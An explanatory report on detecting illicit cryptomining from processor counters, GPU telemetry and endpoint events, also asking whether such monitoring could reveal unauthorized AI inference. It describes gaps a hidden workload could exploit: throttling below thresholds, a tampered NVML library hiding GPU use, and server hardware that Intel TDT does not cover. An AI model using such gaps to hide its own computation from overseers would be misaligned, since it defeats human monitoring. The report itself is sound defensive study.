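# Detecting illicit cryptomining from hardware telemetry and endpoint evidence, and whether the same methods could reveal unauthorized AI inference

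## What is illicit mining, and what evidence does a computer give of it?

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The intruder collects the coins, while the owner pays for the electricity and has a slower machine. Mining is otherwise legitimate, so the same program can be lawful on one computer and cryptojacking on another. *SoK* (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 42 research papers and 45 major attacks. The cases include mining code in YouTube advertisements, in a plugin that thousands of websites had taken from the UK government, and on US Department of Defense servers, where a miner had produced 35.4 Monero coins.

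In 2022, Microsoft distinguished three forms of mining software: ordinary program files, scripts that run in a web browser while a page stays open, and "fileless" miners, which run in memory by misusing legitimate tools already on the machine.

Illicit mining is common. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that the company's security products detected miners on the computers of 213,003 users between April and June 2026, about three times the number hit by ransomware. Its *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025. Non-mobile statistics* gives a higher figure for that quarter, more than 254,000. The number of new miner variants rose, however, to 6,067 in the second quarter of 2026, almost twice as many as in the quarter before. These figures cover only Kaspersky users who agreed to share data and only miners that the products recognized, so they don't measure how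 many miners went unnoticed.

Defenders look for mining in a machine's telemetry (the readings it reports about its own activity) and in the traces that programs leave in the operating system. How well do these methods work, and could they also reveal a neural network running without permission on a graphics processor (GPU)?

### Why a miner has to keep computing

A cryptocurrency stores its transactions in a chain of blocks, and many currencies use a rule called proof of work to decide who may add the next block. Each block has a header containing a fingerprint of the previous block and a number, the nonce, that the miner can change. The miner puts the header through a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without carrying it out. The miner keeps changing the nonce and repeating the calculation until the result meets the network's difficulty target. The block is then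 valid, and the first miner to broadcast it collects the reward.

Miners can find a valid block only by trial and error, so their income depends on how many hashes they compute. Suppose each hash succeeds with probability *p* and a valid block pays a reward *R*. A machine that computes *h* hashes a second for *t* seconds then earns, on average, *p* × *h* × *t* × *R*. The intruder cannot change *p* or *R*. Running the miner at half speed to attract less attention halves the average income, and so does losing access to the machine halfway through the planned time.

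A miner earns almost nothing in a few seconds, so it has to keep running, and a monitor that misses it can check again a minute later. Malware that copies a password file, by contrast, may finish in seconds. If each check had a 5% chance of catching a running miner, and the checks were independent, sixty checks would catch about 95% of miners. Real checks are not independent, because a detector that misjudges a program once will probably misjudge it again, so repetition helps much less in practice.

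A miner is also hard to distinguish from legitimate software. Tekiner and colleagues point out that it does little except calculate and send back results, and that antivirus products built to spot harmful behavior commonly mistake it for a demanding application. *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime, lists unusual processor or GPU activity as a common indicator, especially on a machine that should be idle. Heavy use alone is weak evidence when a machine is busy with video editing or scientific computing.

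The choice of currency affects where to look. Specialized chips now dominate Bitcoin mining, so ordinary computers can earn little from it. Monero's hash algorithm, RandomX, favors ordinary processors, and Monero payments are hard to trace. Tekiner and colleagues give both properties as reasons attackers prefer Monero.

### Performance counters

Every modern processor has a performance monitoring unit (PMU), whose registers count low-level events while programs run. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Foreman, 2018) lists the usual ones: clock cycles, instructions, branches, wrongly predicted branches, and cache misses, which occur when the processor's fast local memory does not hold the data a program needs. Chip designers added the counters to help programmers find out why software ran slowly. Dedicated circuits do the counting, so it barely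 slows the running program. A monitor reads the totals at fixed intervals, and one study in the survey used intervals of 1, 10 and 100 milliseconds. A program that repeats one calculation for hours tends to produce the same proportions of events in each interval.

Not every program may read them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security*, the administrator account and any process with the CAP_PERFMON privilege can monitor the whole system. A system setting controls what everyone else can do. Its stricter levels limit ordinary users to counting events in individual processes, and the strictest also hides events inside the operating system's kernel. A security product that monitors a whole machine therefore needs elevated privileges.

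Counters may also be unavailable in a rented virtual machine until the cloud provider turns them on. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can usually give each one its own virtual counters, but Foreman notes that this option is usually off by default.

The counts show how a program used the processor, but not who started it or whether the owner agreed. A processor's counters also do not cover calculations on a separate GPU.

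### Power and temperature

Calculation uses electricity and produces heat, and most machines measure both at several points. *Bit2Watt* (2026), a paper about GPU workloads that exploit weaknesses in power infrastructure, compares the common interfaces:

| Interface | What it covers | Readings per second | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL, an energy counter in the processor | Processor | 1,000 | Cumulative energy |
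| NVML, NVIDIA's management library | GPU | 450 | Power, utilization, temperature |
| Baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board | Whole server | 1,000 | Power, voltage, current |
| Power distribution unit, which feeds a rack of servers | Rack | 1 | Power, energy, voltage, current |

Software on the machine reads RAPL through the operating system. Server administrators query the management controller, and whoever runs the building usually has access to the power distribution units. The controller and the distribution units measure from outside the server's operating system, which matters if an intruder has taken over that system.

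However, power readings combine the energy use of everything being measured. A processor's total does not separate the energy used by a miner from that used by a spreadsheet, and one mining server accounts for only a small part of a rack's large and changing total.

Temperature also responds slowly. *Bit2Watt*'s table covers how often software can request a reading, but heat takes minutes to build up. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded an NVIDIA L40S GPU ten times a second under several kinds of load. During sustained, rapid memory access, the temperature rose from 39°C to 65°C over 300 seconds. The sensor is in the GPU chip, so it measured the memory's heat only indirectly. More activity does not always mean more power, either. When a program only copied data off the same GPU, the card drew 33.6 watts, less than the 44.6 watts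 it drew when idle.

### GPU readings through NVML

The standard source of hardware telemetry for NVIDIA GPUs is the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which the *NVML API Reference Guide* describes as a programming interface for monitoring and managing GPUs. NVML supplies the figures shown by the command-line tool nvidia-smi. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine NVML readings once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic to and from the card. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the GPU's work. None of them exposes a program's code, a neural network's contents or the data the network processes.

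GPUs also have detailed performance counters, but reading them can slow programs too much for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system that collected them with a profiler, a tool for debugging GPU programs, and lengthened running times by 1,200 to 5,300%.

NVML's utilization and power figures are easy to misread. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines "GPU utilization" as the percentage of a short period, between a sixth of a second and one second, in which at least one program was executing on the GPU. A small job that runs continuously on a fraction of the chip can therefore register 100%. On most recent GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the standard power request returns an average over the last second, so a monitor that asks 450 times a second mostly gets overlapping averages and misses brief swings in power. NVIDIA also offers a separate instantaneous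 reading. However, *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the built-in power sensor is widely used in research but thinly documented, which is a reason for caution about small differences in watts.

NVML can also list the processes using a GPU and report utilization for each, which would help a defender trace a suspicious load to a program. But administrators can restrict some functions to privileged users, and per-process utilization is unavailable on a GPU that its operator has partitioned for several users.

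All of this passes through software on the monitored machine, so trusting a reading means trusting that machine. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, November 2026) describes a Linux miner that came with an altered copy of NVML to hide its GPU activity.

### Software events

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops, desktops and servers, which security staff call endpoints. It records events as they happen, such as a process starting, one program inserting code into another, or a program being set to launch at every startup. It alerts the organization's security team and can stop a process automatically.

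This evidence supplies context that hardware readings lack. Microsoft described a miner called Mehcrypt that added itself to the list of programs that start with Windows and later placed its mining code inside the text editor Notepad. Processor use then jumped to its maximum and stayed there. Many programs use a whole processor, and some legitimate ones start with the computer, but a text editor that uses the whole processor after another program has altered its memory is much harder to explain innocently. Microsoft's antivirus blocked the miner by combining evidence of such events with results from Intel Threat Detection Technology, which applies machine learning to PMU readings.

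EDR can miss activity on a computer. Kaspersky notes that security products often cannot see inside virtual machines, and that a ransomware group has been hiding its tools in one for that reason. EDR also has to be installed and running, and on a forgotten server it may well not be.

### From readings to a verdict

The simplest way to detect mining from hardware telemetry is to set a threshold, such as an alert when cache misses pass a certain level. According to Foreman, thresholds take little computation and can serve as a first filter for slower methods, but they can produce many false alarms where legitimate programs vary widely.

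A classifier is a program that assigns each set of readings to a category, such as "mining" or "not mining". It usually learns to do this from training data, which are past readings that people have labeled. A one-class detector is instead fitted only to permitted activity and flags whatever looks different. It needs no examples of miners, but it will also flag a harmless program that was absent from the data used to fit it.

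Two numbers describe how well a classifier performs. The detection rate is the share of real cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity it wrongly flags. Suppose an office has 1,000 computers, 10 of them mining, and a detector flags 9 of the miners and 30 of the 990 harmless machines. Its detection rate is 90%, and its false-positive rate is about 3%. Even with this low false-positive rate, 30 of the 39 alerts are false because harmless machines far outnumber miners.

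Published results can look much better than they would in that office. Rahman and Tajdari report that their GPU classifier had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06% before they tested it against disguised workloads. About 62% of the runs in their data were the kind they wanted to detect, so most alerts were bound to be right. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A detector that checks a computer every 30 seconds makes 2,880 checks a day, and if it wrongly flagged 3% of them, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day on that one computer. A usable product needs a far lower false-positive rate or has to wait for several suspicious readings before it alerts anyone.

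### Training and inference

A neural network is a large calculation whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Inference means running a finished network to get an output, such as an answer to a typed question. It takes one forward pass through the network, or many in succession when a language model generates a long answer, and it doesn't change the weights. Training sets the weights. After the forward pass, it runs a backward pass to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, then updates the weights. Rahman and Tajdari note that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a training step needs roughly three times the arithmetic of inference on the same data.

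They built their classifier to recognize training, because proposals to regulate AI often set limits on training runs. It groups inference with cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs as non-training. A high score shows that NVML readings contain a good deal of information about what a GPU is doing, but not that a monitor could distinguish inference from everything else. They also did not examine whether the workloads were authorized.

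Unauthorized inference may also lack the steady activity that helps reveal mining. A miner earns money only while it runs, whereas a language model computes only when someone sends it a prompt, so an intruder's model could sit idle for hours. It is even harder to tell whether inference is authorized. Few offices want any mining on their computers, so correctly detecting it is almost enough to show that it is unauthorized. A company that runs language models all day expects to see inference on its GPUs, and would have to work out which of it was not its own.

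## How does mining show up in a processor's performance counters?

Because a miner repeats one calculation, its performance counter readings stay in steady proportions, even if an intruder renames or disguises its files. Other programs produce different proportions because some cause the processor to mispredict many branches and some spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Researchers have used these differences to identify mining, with scores close to 100% in laboratory tests, and Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes a commercial product that works on the same principle. The usefulness of the laboratory scores depends largely on which harmless programs the researchers compared with the miners.

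### How the counters work

A modern processor can count more than a hundred kinds of event, but only a few at a time. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at two to eight, with four on Intel processors and six on AMD. *Security and RAS in the Computing Continuum* (2024) attributes the limit to design and cost.

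A monitoring program first chooses which events to count. For each one, it writes a code into a control register in the processor's performance monitoring unit (PMU) and specifies whether to include the operating system's work. The PMU then adds one to the matching counter each time the event occurs.

The monitor can use the counter in two ways. The simpler is to read the total at fixed intervals and subtract the previous reading. If the instruction counter rises from 900 million to 1.1 billion in a tenth of a second, the processor completed 200 million instructions in that time. The other way is sampling, in which the monitor sets the counter to overflow after, for example, a million cache misses. Each overflow interrupts the program, and the operating system records which instruction was running. After many interruptions, a programmer can see which part of the code causes the misses. Frequent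 interruptions slow the program, and a detector that only has to recognize a type of work usually needs only the totals.

If the monitor asks for more events than the processor has counters, the operating system makes the events take turns. Linux's perf tool counts one group of events for a few milliseconds, switches to the next group, and scales up each result:

estimated count = recorded count × (total time ÷ time spent counting)

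If perf counted cache misses for 25 of 100 milliseconds and recorded 300,000, it would report an estimate of 1.2 million. That estimate is accurate only if the program behaved the same way during the other 75 milliseconds. Mining is usually steady, so it suits this kind of measurement better than a program that works in short bursts.

Using fewer events avoids the estimates but gives the classifier less information. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,700 samples of malware and 3,700 of harmless activity. A neural network classified 82.3% of samples correctly with 16 events, 79.0% with four and 76.6% with two. They tested malware in general, which is more varied than mining. For mining, *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (2023) describes how to find the most informative events, so that a consumer processor can count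 them all at once. The resulting detector was about 96% accurate.

The operating system also has to work out which program caused the events. Each processor core has its own counters, and a core may switch between programs hundreds of times a second. To follow one program, the operating system saves the count whenever it pauses that program and restores it when the program resumes. Miners usually run several threads, one on each core, so a detector has to add the threads' counts together. A detector can instead count all events on a core, but the miner's events mix with those of every other program running there.

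*HPCCFA* (2026) notes that when the same code runs again, the number of completed instructions and taken branches stays the same, but cache hits and misses can differ. A detector that uses cache events therefore has to look for a typical range instead of an exact number.

### Why mining leaves a steady pattern

Monero is the most useful example because intruders so often mine it. It switched to its current family of algorithms, RandomX, in late 2019. In the version that Monero adopted then, each mining thread has a scratchpad, a working area of 2 MiB that is small enough to fit in the cache of many processors. All the threads share a dataset of about 2 GiB, which has to stay in main memory. The miner computes a hash as follows:

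1. It fills the scratchpad with data derived from the block header and nonce. This step uses AES, an encryption method for which most processors have special instructions.
2. It generates a random program of 256 instructions, which include integer and floating-point arithmetic, branches, and reads and writes to the scratchpad.
3. It runs the program 2,048 times in a loop and reads a different piece of the dataset on each pass.
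4. It uses the result to generate another program, and continues until it has run eight.
5. It condenses the final result into a hash and checks it against the difficulty target.

The random programs make it hard to build a specialized chip for RandomX, because such a chip would need most of the abilities of an ordinary processor. The counter readings still stay fairly steady, because the algorithm fixes how often each type of instruction appears on average and each reading covers many programs. If a thread computes 500 hashes a second, a reading taken over a tenth of a second covers 50 hashes, or 400 random programs. The average over *n* independent programs varies 1/√*n* as much as a single program does, which is one-twentieth for 400 programs. If the share of floating-point instructions typically differed by 10% from one program to the next, the readings would differ by about 0.5%.

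Reading the dataset also produces constant memory traffic. Eight programs with 2,048 passes each make 16,384 dataset reads per hash, or about eight million a second for this thread. A cache-miss counter would therefore tend to show a high and steady rate.

An intruder can rewrite the mining software but cannot change the underlying calculation to disguise it, because the network would reject the results. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) points out that changing the mining algorithm requires revising the blockchain's protocol. Changing how a miner communicates with its mining pool (a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards) is much easier, so detectors that examine network traffic are easier to evade.

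Currencies sometimes revise their protocols. Monero used an algorithm called CryptoNight before RandomX, and a detector trained on CryptoNight would have needed new examples after the change. The mining software has changed less. Trellix analyzed an infection from late 2025 in which intruders used a customized wrapper around XMRig, a widely used open-source program for mining Monero.

Other programs also produce steady patterns. A scientific simulation may repeat one calculation for hours, and compressing a large video keeps a processor doing similar work for a long time. A detector has to distinguish these programs from miners, and a test that omits them will make the task look easier than it is.

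### Distinguishing miners from other demanding programs

Conti, Gangwal and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, included many demanding programs in their test. They used two Linux laptops, one with an Intel Core i7-7500U processor and the other with an i7-8550U. On each, they ran miners for 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 harmless tasks:

- 3D rendering, video encoding and unpacking a compressed archive
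- a molecular simulation and a program for displaying molecules
- a mathematical puzzle and a machine-learning program
- a stress test that loaded the processor, memory and disk together
- a Netflix film, Skype calls and the game Team Fortress 2

They recorded each program 50 times, which gave 1,100 recordings per laptop. Each recording lasted 30 seconds and contained counts of 28 events, read ten times a second. Most were PMU events, such as branches and cache misses, but a few came from the operating system, such as switches between programs. The laptops could not count so many PMU events at once, so perf would have had to alternate among the events.

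A recording contains 300 readings of each of 28 events, or 8,400 numbers. The detector summarizes each event with 12 statistics, including its average and variance, which reduces the recording to 336 numbers.

The third step puts the counts on a common scale, because instruction counts run into the hundreds of millions while some other events are rare. The detector takes each count, subtracts that event's average in the training recordings, and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts vary. Suppose a miner averages 1.2 million cache misses per reading, and the training recordings average 0.6 million with a standard deviation of 0.4 million. The miner's scaled value is (1.2 − 0.6) ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, which means its cache misses are 1.5 standard deviations above the training average.

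Finally, a classifier called a random forest labels the numbers as "mining" or "not mining". It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree might test whether cache misses are above 1 on the common scale and then whether their variance is low. Each tree produces its own label, and the forest outputs the most common one.

Conti and colleagues used counts per tenth of a second, which fall if the program runs more slowly. A detector can reduce this problem by dividing each count by the number of instructions executed. For example, a miner with 1.2 million cache misses in 200 million instructions has six misses per thousand instructions. At half the speed, it might have 0.6 million misses in 100 million instructions, which is the same rate.

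The random forest correctly classified every test recording from the first laptop and 99.9% of those from the second. It was almost as accurate with recordings of only five seconds. It also identified which currency a miner was producing with about 98.7% accuracy on both laptops, which supports the idea that each algorithm has its own pattern.

These results are impressive, but the test was easier than the list of programs suggests. Conti and colleagues trained the classifier on a random 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, so it had already seen about 45 recordings of each program from the same laptop. They also ran each program on its own, restarted the laptop before each recording, and left out the program's startup phase. On an ordinary computer, a miner would share the processor's caches with whatever else the owner was running.

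The researchers also tested the classifier on unfamiliar mining software. They trained it on one of three Bitcoin miners and tested it on another, and overall accuracy was at least 99.7% for every combination. Bitcoin was one of 22 programs, so missing every Bitcoin recording would have lowered accuracy to about 95% or less. The classifier had evidently learned to recognize the Bitcoin calculation, not just a particular miner. The researchers did not test it on harmless programs that were absent from its training data, so the results don't show how often it would mistake an unfamiliar, computationally demanding program for a miner.

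A classifier trained on one laptop worked on another with the same processor model, but it also failed on a laptop with a different model. Processors differ in speed and cache size, so identical code can produce different counts. Conti and colleagues argue that the number of processor models is finite and that collecting data for each is manageable. That may be realistic for a large security company, but an organization with many types of computer would find it laborious.

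The experiment also predates Monero's switch from CryptoNight to RandomX, and it covered only CPU mining. Conti and colleagues expected their method to work for GPUs but left that for later research. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* reports that detection with processor counters failed when the miner moved to the GPU. Adding GPU readings solved the problem in that study, with a result of 99.86% for GPU mining.

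### Counting the operations used in hashing

Conti and colleagues used the classifier to determine which events mattered. *A Cross-stack Approach Towards Defending Against Cryptojacking*, by Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues, instead starts from the arithmetic of hash functions, which scramble data with three simple operations. A shift moves the bits of a number sideways and drops those pushed past the end. A rotation also moves the bits sideways but brings those pushed past one end back at the other. An exclusive or (XOR) compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they differ.

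Lachtar and colleagues designed a new counter that totals these operations and tested it on a simulated four-core processor. The processor marks the relevant instructions as it decodes them and updates the counter when they finish. When the operating system switches programs, it reads the counter and adds the number to the total for the program that was running. All of a program's threads share one total, so spreading the work across several cores does not hide it. The system raises an alert if a program exceeds 2.5 billion of these operations in a minute.

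Counting rotations alone would have distinguished hashing from most other work. SHA-2, a common hash function, used 89 million right rotations per billion instructions, while most of the benchmark programs used none. But a programmer can replace a rotation with shifts and one more operation with little loss of speed, so Lachtar and colleagues counted all three types of operation together.

The design detected Monero and Zcash mining every time, with a false-positive rate below 2%. The harmless programs included 125 applications, such as office software, Chrome and the programming tool Eclipse. Among these applications, Ramme, an Instagram client, had the highest count, with 5.3 billion operations in an hour, compared with 342 billion for Monero mining. The only false alarms came from running cryptographic functions continuously.

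Most of these applications are easy to distinguish from a miner because they spend much of their time waiting for the user. The SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks, a collection of demanding programs for measuring processor speed, are harder to distinguish. One of them, libquantum, used 124 million left shifts per billion instructions. If the simulated 2 GHz processor completed one instruction per cycle, libquantum would pass the limit of 2.5 billion operations in about ten seconds. Lachtar and colleagues do not list it among the false alarms, but the figures are hard to compare because they report the benchmarks' counts per billion instructions and the applications' counts over time. A limit based on these operations' share of all instructions might be safer, since SHA-2 used about three times as many of them per instruction as libquantum.

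A miner can also stay below the limit by running slowly. Monero's 342 billion operations an hour are 5.7 billion a minute, so a miner running at less than about 44% of that speed would stay below the limit, though its earnings would fall in proportion. Lachtar and colleagues say their design still works when a miner cuts its speed by more than half. By this calculation, that holds only up to a cut of about 56%.

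RandomX may be harder to detect than the hash functions in these tests. Lachtar and colleagues describe SHA-3 as the core of Monero mining, and SHA-3 consists largely of rotations and XORs. RandomX programs also do a lot of other arithmetic, so the three operations make up a smaller share of the work. More fundamentally, the design needs a new counter, which a software update cannot add to an existing processor.

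### Detectors that use the operating system's figures

Windows also uses the term "performance counter" for figures that the operating system keeps, such as the percentage of processor time in use, the amount of free memory and the number of bytes sent over the network. These figures are easier to collect than PMU events, but they show how busy a computer is and little about what it is calculating.

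*CryingJackpot* (Gomes, Dias and Correia) combines 61 of these Windows figures with 37 measures of network traffic. Its detector needs no examples of mining. It averages each computer's readings over periods of 10 minutes to two hours, then groups similar computers. Three algorithms do the grouping, and the detector flags a computer if at least two of them put it in a group of its own. The network measures emphasize internet addresses that only one computer contacts, because such an address may belong to a mining pool.

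The best F1 score was 97%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

Using both kinds of data raised the best score by 4.5% compared with the Windows figures alone. Detection was worse for browser miners that ran for less than three minutes, partly because averaging over a longer period diluted their effect.

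Gomes and colleagues recorded harmless activity on nine real computers for a day. Three had light use, three had ordinary office use, and three had heavy use that included virtual machines, Photoshop and many browser tabs. They also recorded ten computers with miners. To simulate a network of 300 to 400 computers, they copied the recordings and randomly changed the values in each copy by up to a third. Copies of recordings from nine computers probably resemble one another more than recordings from hundreds of real computers would, which makes a miner easier to pick out.

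The method also assumes that infected computers are rare. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when several computers are mining, because it may group them together. This is a serious weakness, since an intruder who infects one office computer may well infect others.

*DeCrypto Pro* (Mani, Pasumarti and colleagues, 2020) also used Windows figures, but trained its classifiers on labeled examples. The system chooses among three classifiers according to the computing power available. The two lighter ones are a random forest and k-nearest neighbors, which compares a new sample with the most similar past ones. The third is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that tracks how readings change over time. According to the paper, compression and encoding programs are particularly hard to distinguish from miners because they perform similar operations on bits.

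Gomes and Correia, in *Cryptojacking Detection with CPU Usage Metrics*, used even less information, relying on processor load alone to try to identify web pages that mine cryptocurrency. For labeled examples of mining, they ran a miner at 20%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the processor's capacity, both on an idle computer and while someone was using it. The harmless examples were an idle computer and ordinary use, mainly web browsing with some Java programs and short scripts. They then tried the detector on thousands of popular websites.

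| Readings for each page | Precision on labeled data | Live pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One core, 15 seconds | 92.5% | 1,837 of 11,489 |
| One core, 60 seconds | 98.3% | 982 of 11,593 |
| Four cores, 60 seconds | 99.7% | 83 of 2,341 |

Gomes and Correia checked all 83 pages flagged in the last test and found no miners. The detector's alerts were 99.7% correct on labeled data, but all of its alerts on these real websites were false. Another classifier with slightly lower laboratory scores flagged only 25 pages, and these were also false alarms. This happened partly because popular websites rarely contain miners, and partly because the labeled data did not represent the variety of real pages. In an earlier test, the flagged pages included a games site and others that loaded large amounts of content.

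The study found that a miner loaded all the processor's cores almost equally, usually within one or two percentage points of one another, while a demanding web page loaded them unevenly. But a simple rule based on this difference missed miners running at full power, and Gomes and Correia warn that other demanding programs on the computer would interfere with it.

### More recent detectors

Mining detectors from 2025 and 2026 tend to use data from the operating system instead of the PMU. *CryptoGuard* (2025), for example, monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Monitoring raised average processor use only from 0.29% to 0.35%, so hardware counters are not the only low-overhead option. The detector collects data for about 35 seconds before its first assessment.

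In *Cybersecurity Approaches to Cryptojacking Detection*, Faieq and Rasheed (2026) tested three classifiers on a public dataset of 95,312 observations, 14,461 of them from cryptojacking. All three were at least 99.99% accurate on a random split of the data. Faieq and Rasheed then trained the classifiers on the earliest 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, which is closer to real use. A random forest and a neural network did as well as before, but the third classifier missed more mining.

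The random forest relied mainly on memory and file-system figures. These describe a machine's state more than the calculation it is performing, so the classifier may partly have learned the dataset's recording conditions. Testing on later data from the same machines might not reveal this.

Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, show how large such an effect can be. They found no public dataset of mining in cloud systems, so they used two datasets of other attacks. In one, a classifier was 99.996% accurate when it used all the data, including the time of each event. The dataset's creators had recorded the attacks in consecutive blocks, so the time alone was almost enough to identify an attack. When the classifier used only five behavioral measurements, its F1 score for attacks fell from 0.999 to 0.59.

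The other dataset's test data included attacks absent from the training data. Accuracy on those test data was 77 to 80%, compared with more than 99.5% when Chakravorty and Elsayed split the training data at random. Neither dataset contains performance counter readings, but a counter experiment could have similar problems if researchers recorded all the miners in one session and all the harmless programs in another. Restarting the laptop before every recording, as Conti and colleagues did, removes traces of the previous program but doesn't remove other differences between sessions.

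## How does Microsoft Defender use Intel's processor readings, and which machines does it cover?

Since April 2021, Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, has used Intel Threat Detection Technology (Intel TDT) to look for mining in PMU readings. Conti and colleagues had tried the same idea on two laptops, but Defender's version shipped to a very large number of PCs. It does not cover servers, and neither Microsoft nor Intel appears to have published how often it catches a miner or raises a false alarm.

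### From the processor to an alert

Microsoft described the process when it announced the feature:

1. The PMU counts low-level events while programs run.
2. Mining repeats the same mathematical operations, which pushes up some of the counts. When usage reaches a threshold, the PMU triggers a signal.
3. A machine-learning model checks whether the readings match the pattern of mining.
4. If they match, Intel TDT alerts Defender.
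5. Defender blocks the miner and notifies the user. In an organization that uses Defender for Endpoint, the business version, the security team also gets an alert.

The threshold saves computation by keeping the model from running when someone is only typing. A miner running slowly enough might also never trigger the model. Microsoft has not said how high the threshold is, which events the PMU counts or what kind of model it uses, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a miner would have to slow down.

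Intel TDT also uses information about which process was running, according to Menting's *The Crucial Role of Silicon in Advanced Threat Detection*, a 2023 report that Intel commissioned from ABI Research. Security companies can adjust each detector's sensitivity. A more sensitive setting catches more miners but causes more false alarms, so the same Intel software could perform differently in two security products.

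The model can run on the integrated GPU, the small graphics processor on the same chip as the main processor, which leaves the main processor free for other work. Microsoft was planning this in 2021, and Defender had adopted it by 2022. The integrated GPU only runs the detector's calculations, so the detector still takes no readings from a separate graphics card.

### The Mehcrypt case

The most detailed public example is Mehcrypt, the miner that hid in Notepad. Microsoft traced the infection to an archive containing a heavily disguised script and AutoIt, a legitimate program for running scripts. When the user opened the archive, AutoIt decoded the script in memory. The script copied itself and AutoIt to a randomly named folder, scheduled the original files for deletion and arranged to run whenever the computer started.

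The script then used process hollowing, which replaces a legitimate program's code in memory while the program keeps its usual name. It first hollowed VBC.exe, a Microsoft programming tool, and used that program to contact the intruder's server. After the server replied, the script put its mining code into notepad.exe.

Defender combined Intel TDT's signal with evidence of the code injection, which made a stronger case than either would have alone. It stopped the process and labeled it "Behavior:Win32/CoinMiner.CN!tdt".

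The processor signal came late in the attack, after the intruder had run a script, changed the startup settings and contacted a server. The delay does the owner little harm if the intruder only wants to mine, but it would matter much more if the intruder also wanted to steal passwords.

Microsoft also reported that Defender was finding miners that misused legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day. That figure covers all of Defender's detection methods and does not separately count the miners that Intel TDT detected or those that Defender would have missed without it. In its product documentation, Microsoft credits the mining detector with blocking one other named campaign, in which YouTube videos about pirated software led to an XMRig miner and information-stealing malware.

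### Virtual machines and servers

According to Microsoft, the detector can find miners inside virtual machines that have no security software of their own. This is plausible because a program in a virtual machine still runs on the physical processor. Defender runs outside the virtual machine, in the main copy of Windows, and can shut the virtual machine down, as Microsoft demonstrated in a video. The detector would help against an intruder who installs a small virtual machine on an office laptop to hide a miner from security software.

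It would not help in most data centers. Microsoft lists these exclusions for Intel TDT in Defender:

- processors designed for servers
- Windows Server
- Windows 10 or 11 on a computer with an Intel Xeon processor, a type common in servers and powerful workstations
- multi-level virtualization, which usually means a virtual machine inside another virtual machine

The claim about virtual machines is therefore compatible with the list of exclusions, because it concerns a virtual machine on an ordinary Windows PC. Most rented virtual machines run on servers, which the detector doesn't support. A company could have Intel TDT on every employee's laptop and still get no processor signal from its cloud systems. Defender can run on servers, but it has to use its other methods there.

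This is a large gap because servers are attractive targets. They tend to have more processor cores than laptops and to run day and night. If every core is equally fast, a 64-core server mining 24 hours a day computes 24 times as many hashes as an 8-core laptop mining 8 hours a day. Servers also run for months without anyone sitting in front of them to notice a noisy fan or a slow program.

The exclusions matter even more for unauthorized AI, because computers with several data-center GPUs generally have server processors. The machines best suited to running a large neural network are therefore mostly outside the detector's coverage. Even on a supported PC, Intel TDT's mining model is meant to detect mining, not neural networks. Microsoft suggested in 2021 that the technology could be trained to recognize other threats, but its examples were ransomware and side-channel attacks, which extract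 secrets from physical or timing effects of computation.

### Which Intel processors have the mining detector?

Intel and Microsoft have given different answers about which generation of Intel Core processors first supported mining detection. When Intel announced the partnership, it wrote in a footnote that detection had arrived with the 10th generation, which dates from 2019. Microsoft's announcement gave the 6th, which dates from about 2015.

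| Source | Oldest generation for mining detection | Oldest generation for ransomware detection |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, April 2021 | 10th | 10th |
| Microsoft, April 2021 | 6th | Not yet in Defender |
| Menting, March 2023 | 6th | 10th |
| Microsoft's product documentation | 6th | 8th |

The evidence better supports the 6th generation as the minimum for mining detection. Microsoft's documentation lists each detector's requirements separately, so it is less likely to have mixed them up, and Menting's later report for Intel also gives the 6th generation. Intel may have introduced the detector on 10th-generation processors and later extended it to older ones, but neither company has explained the difference. Organizations with older PCs would need to test them to confirm that they have this protection.

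Cutress (2021), in *Microsoft and Intel Enable AI-Backed Protection Against CPU Cryptocoin Mining*, noticed the discrepancy at the time. He also concluded that the feature required vPro, Intel's brand for business computers, and corporate management software. Microsoft's documentation does not support either restriction, since it includes ordinary Core processors and the versions of Defender for individuals.

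Cutress had a stronger objection to Intel's figure of "nearly a billion" capable PCs. Intel TDT began in 2018 as a faster way to scan memory, and a PC could count as capable because it supported that older feature. Menting later put the total at more than 1.3 billion. Both figures count PCs that could run some part of Intel TDT, and the number that check for mining could be much smaller.

### Is the detector switched on?

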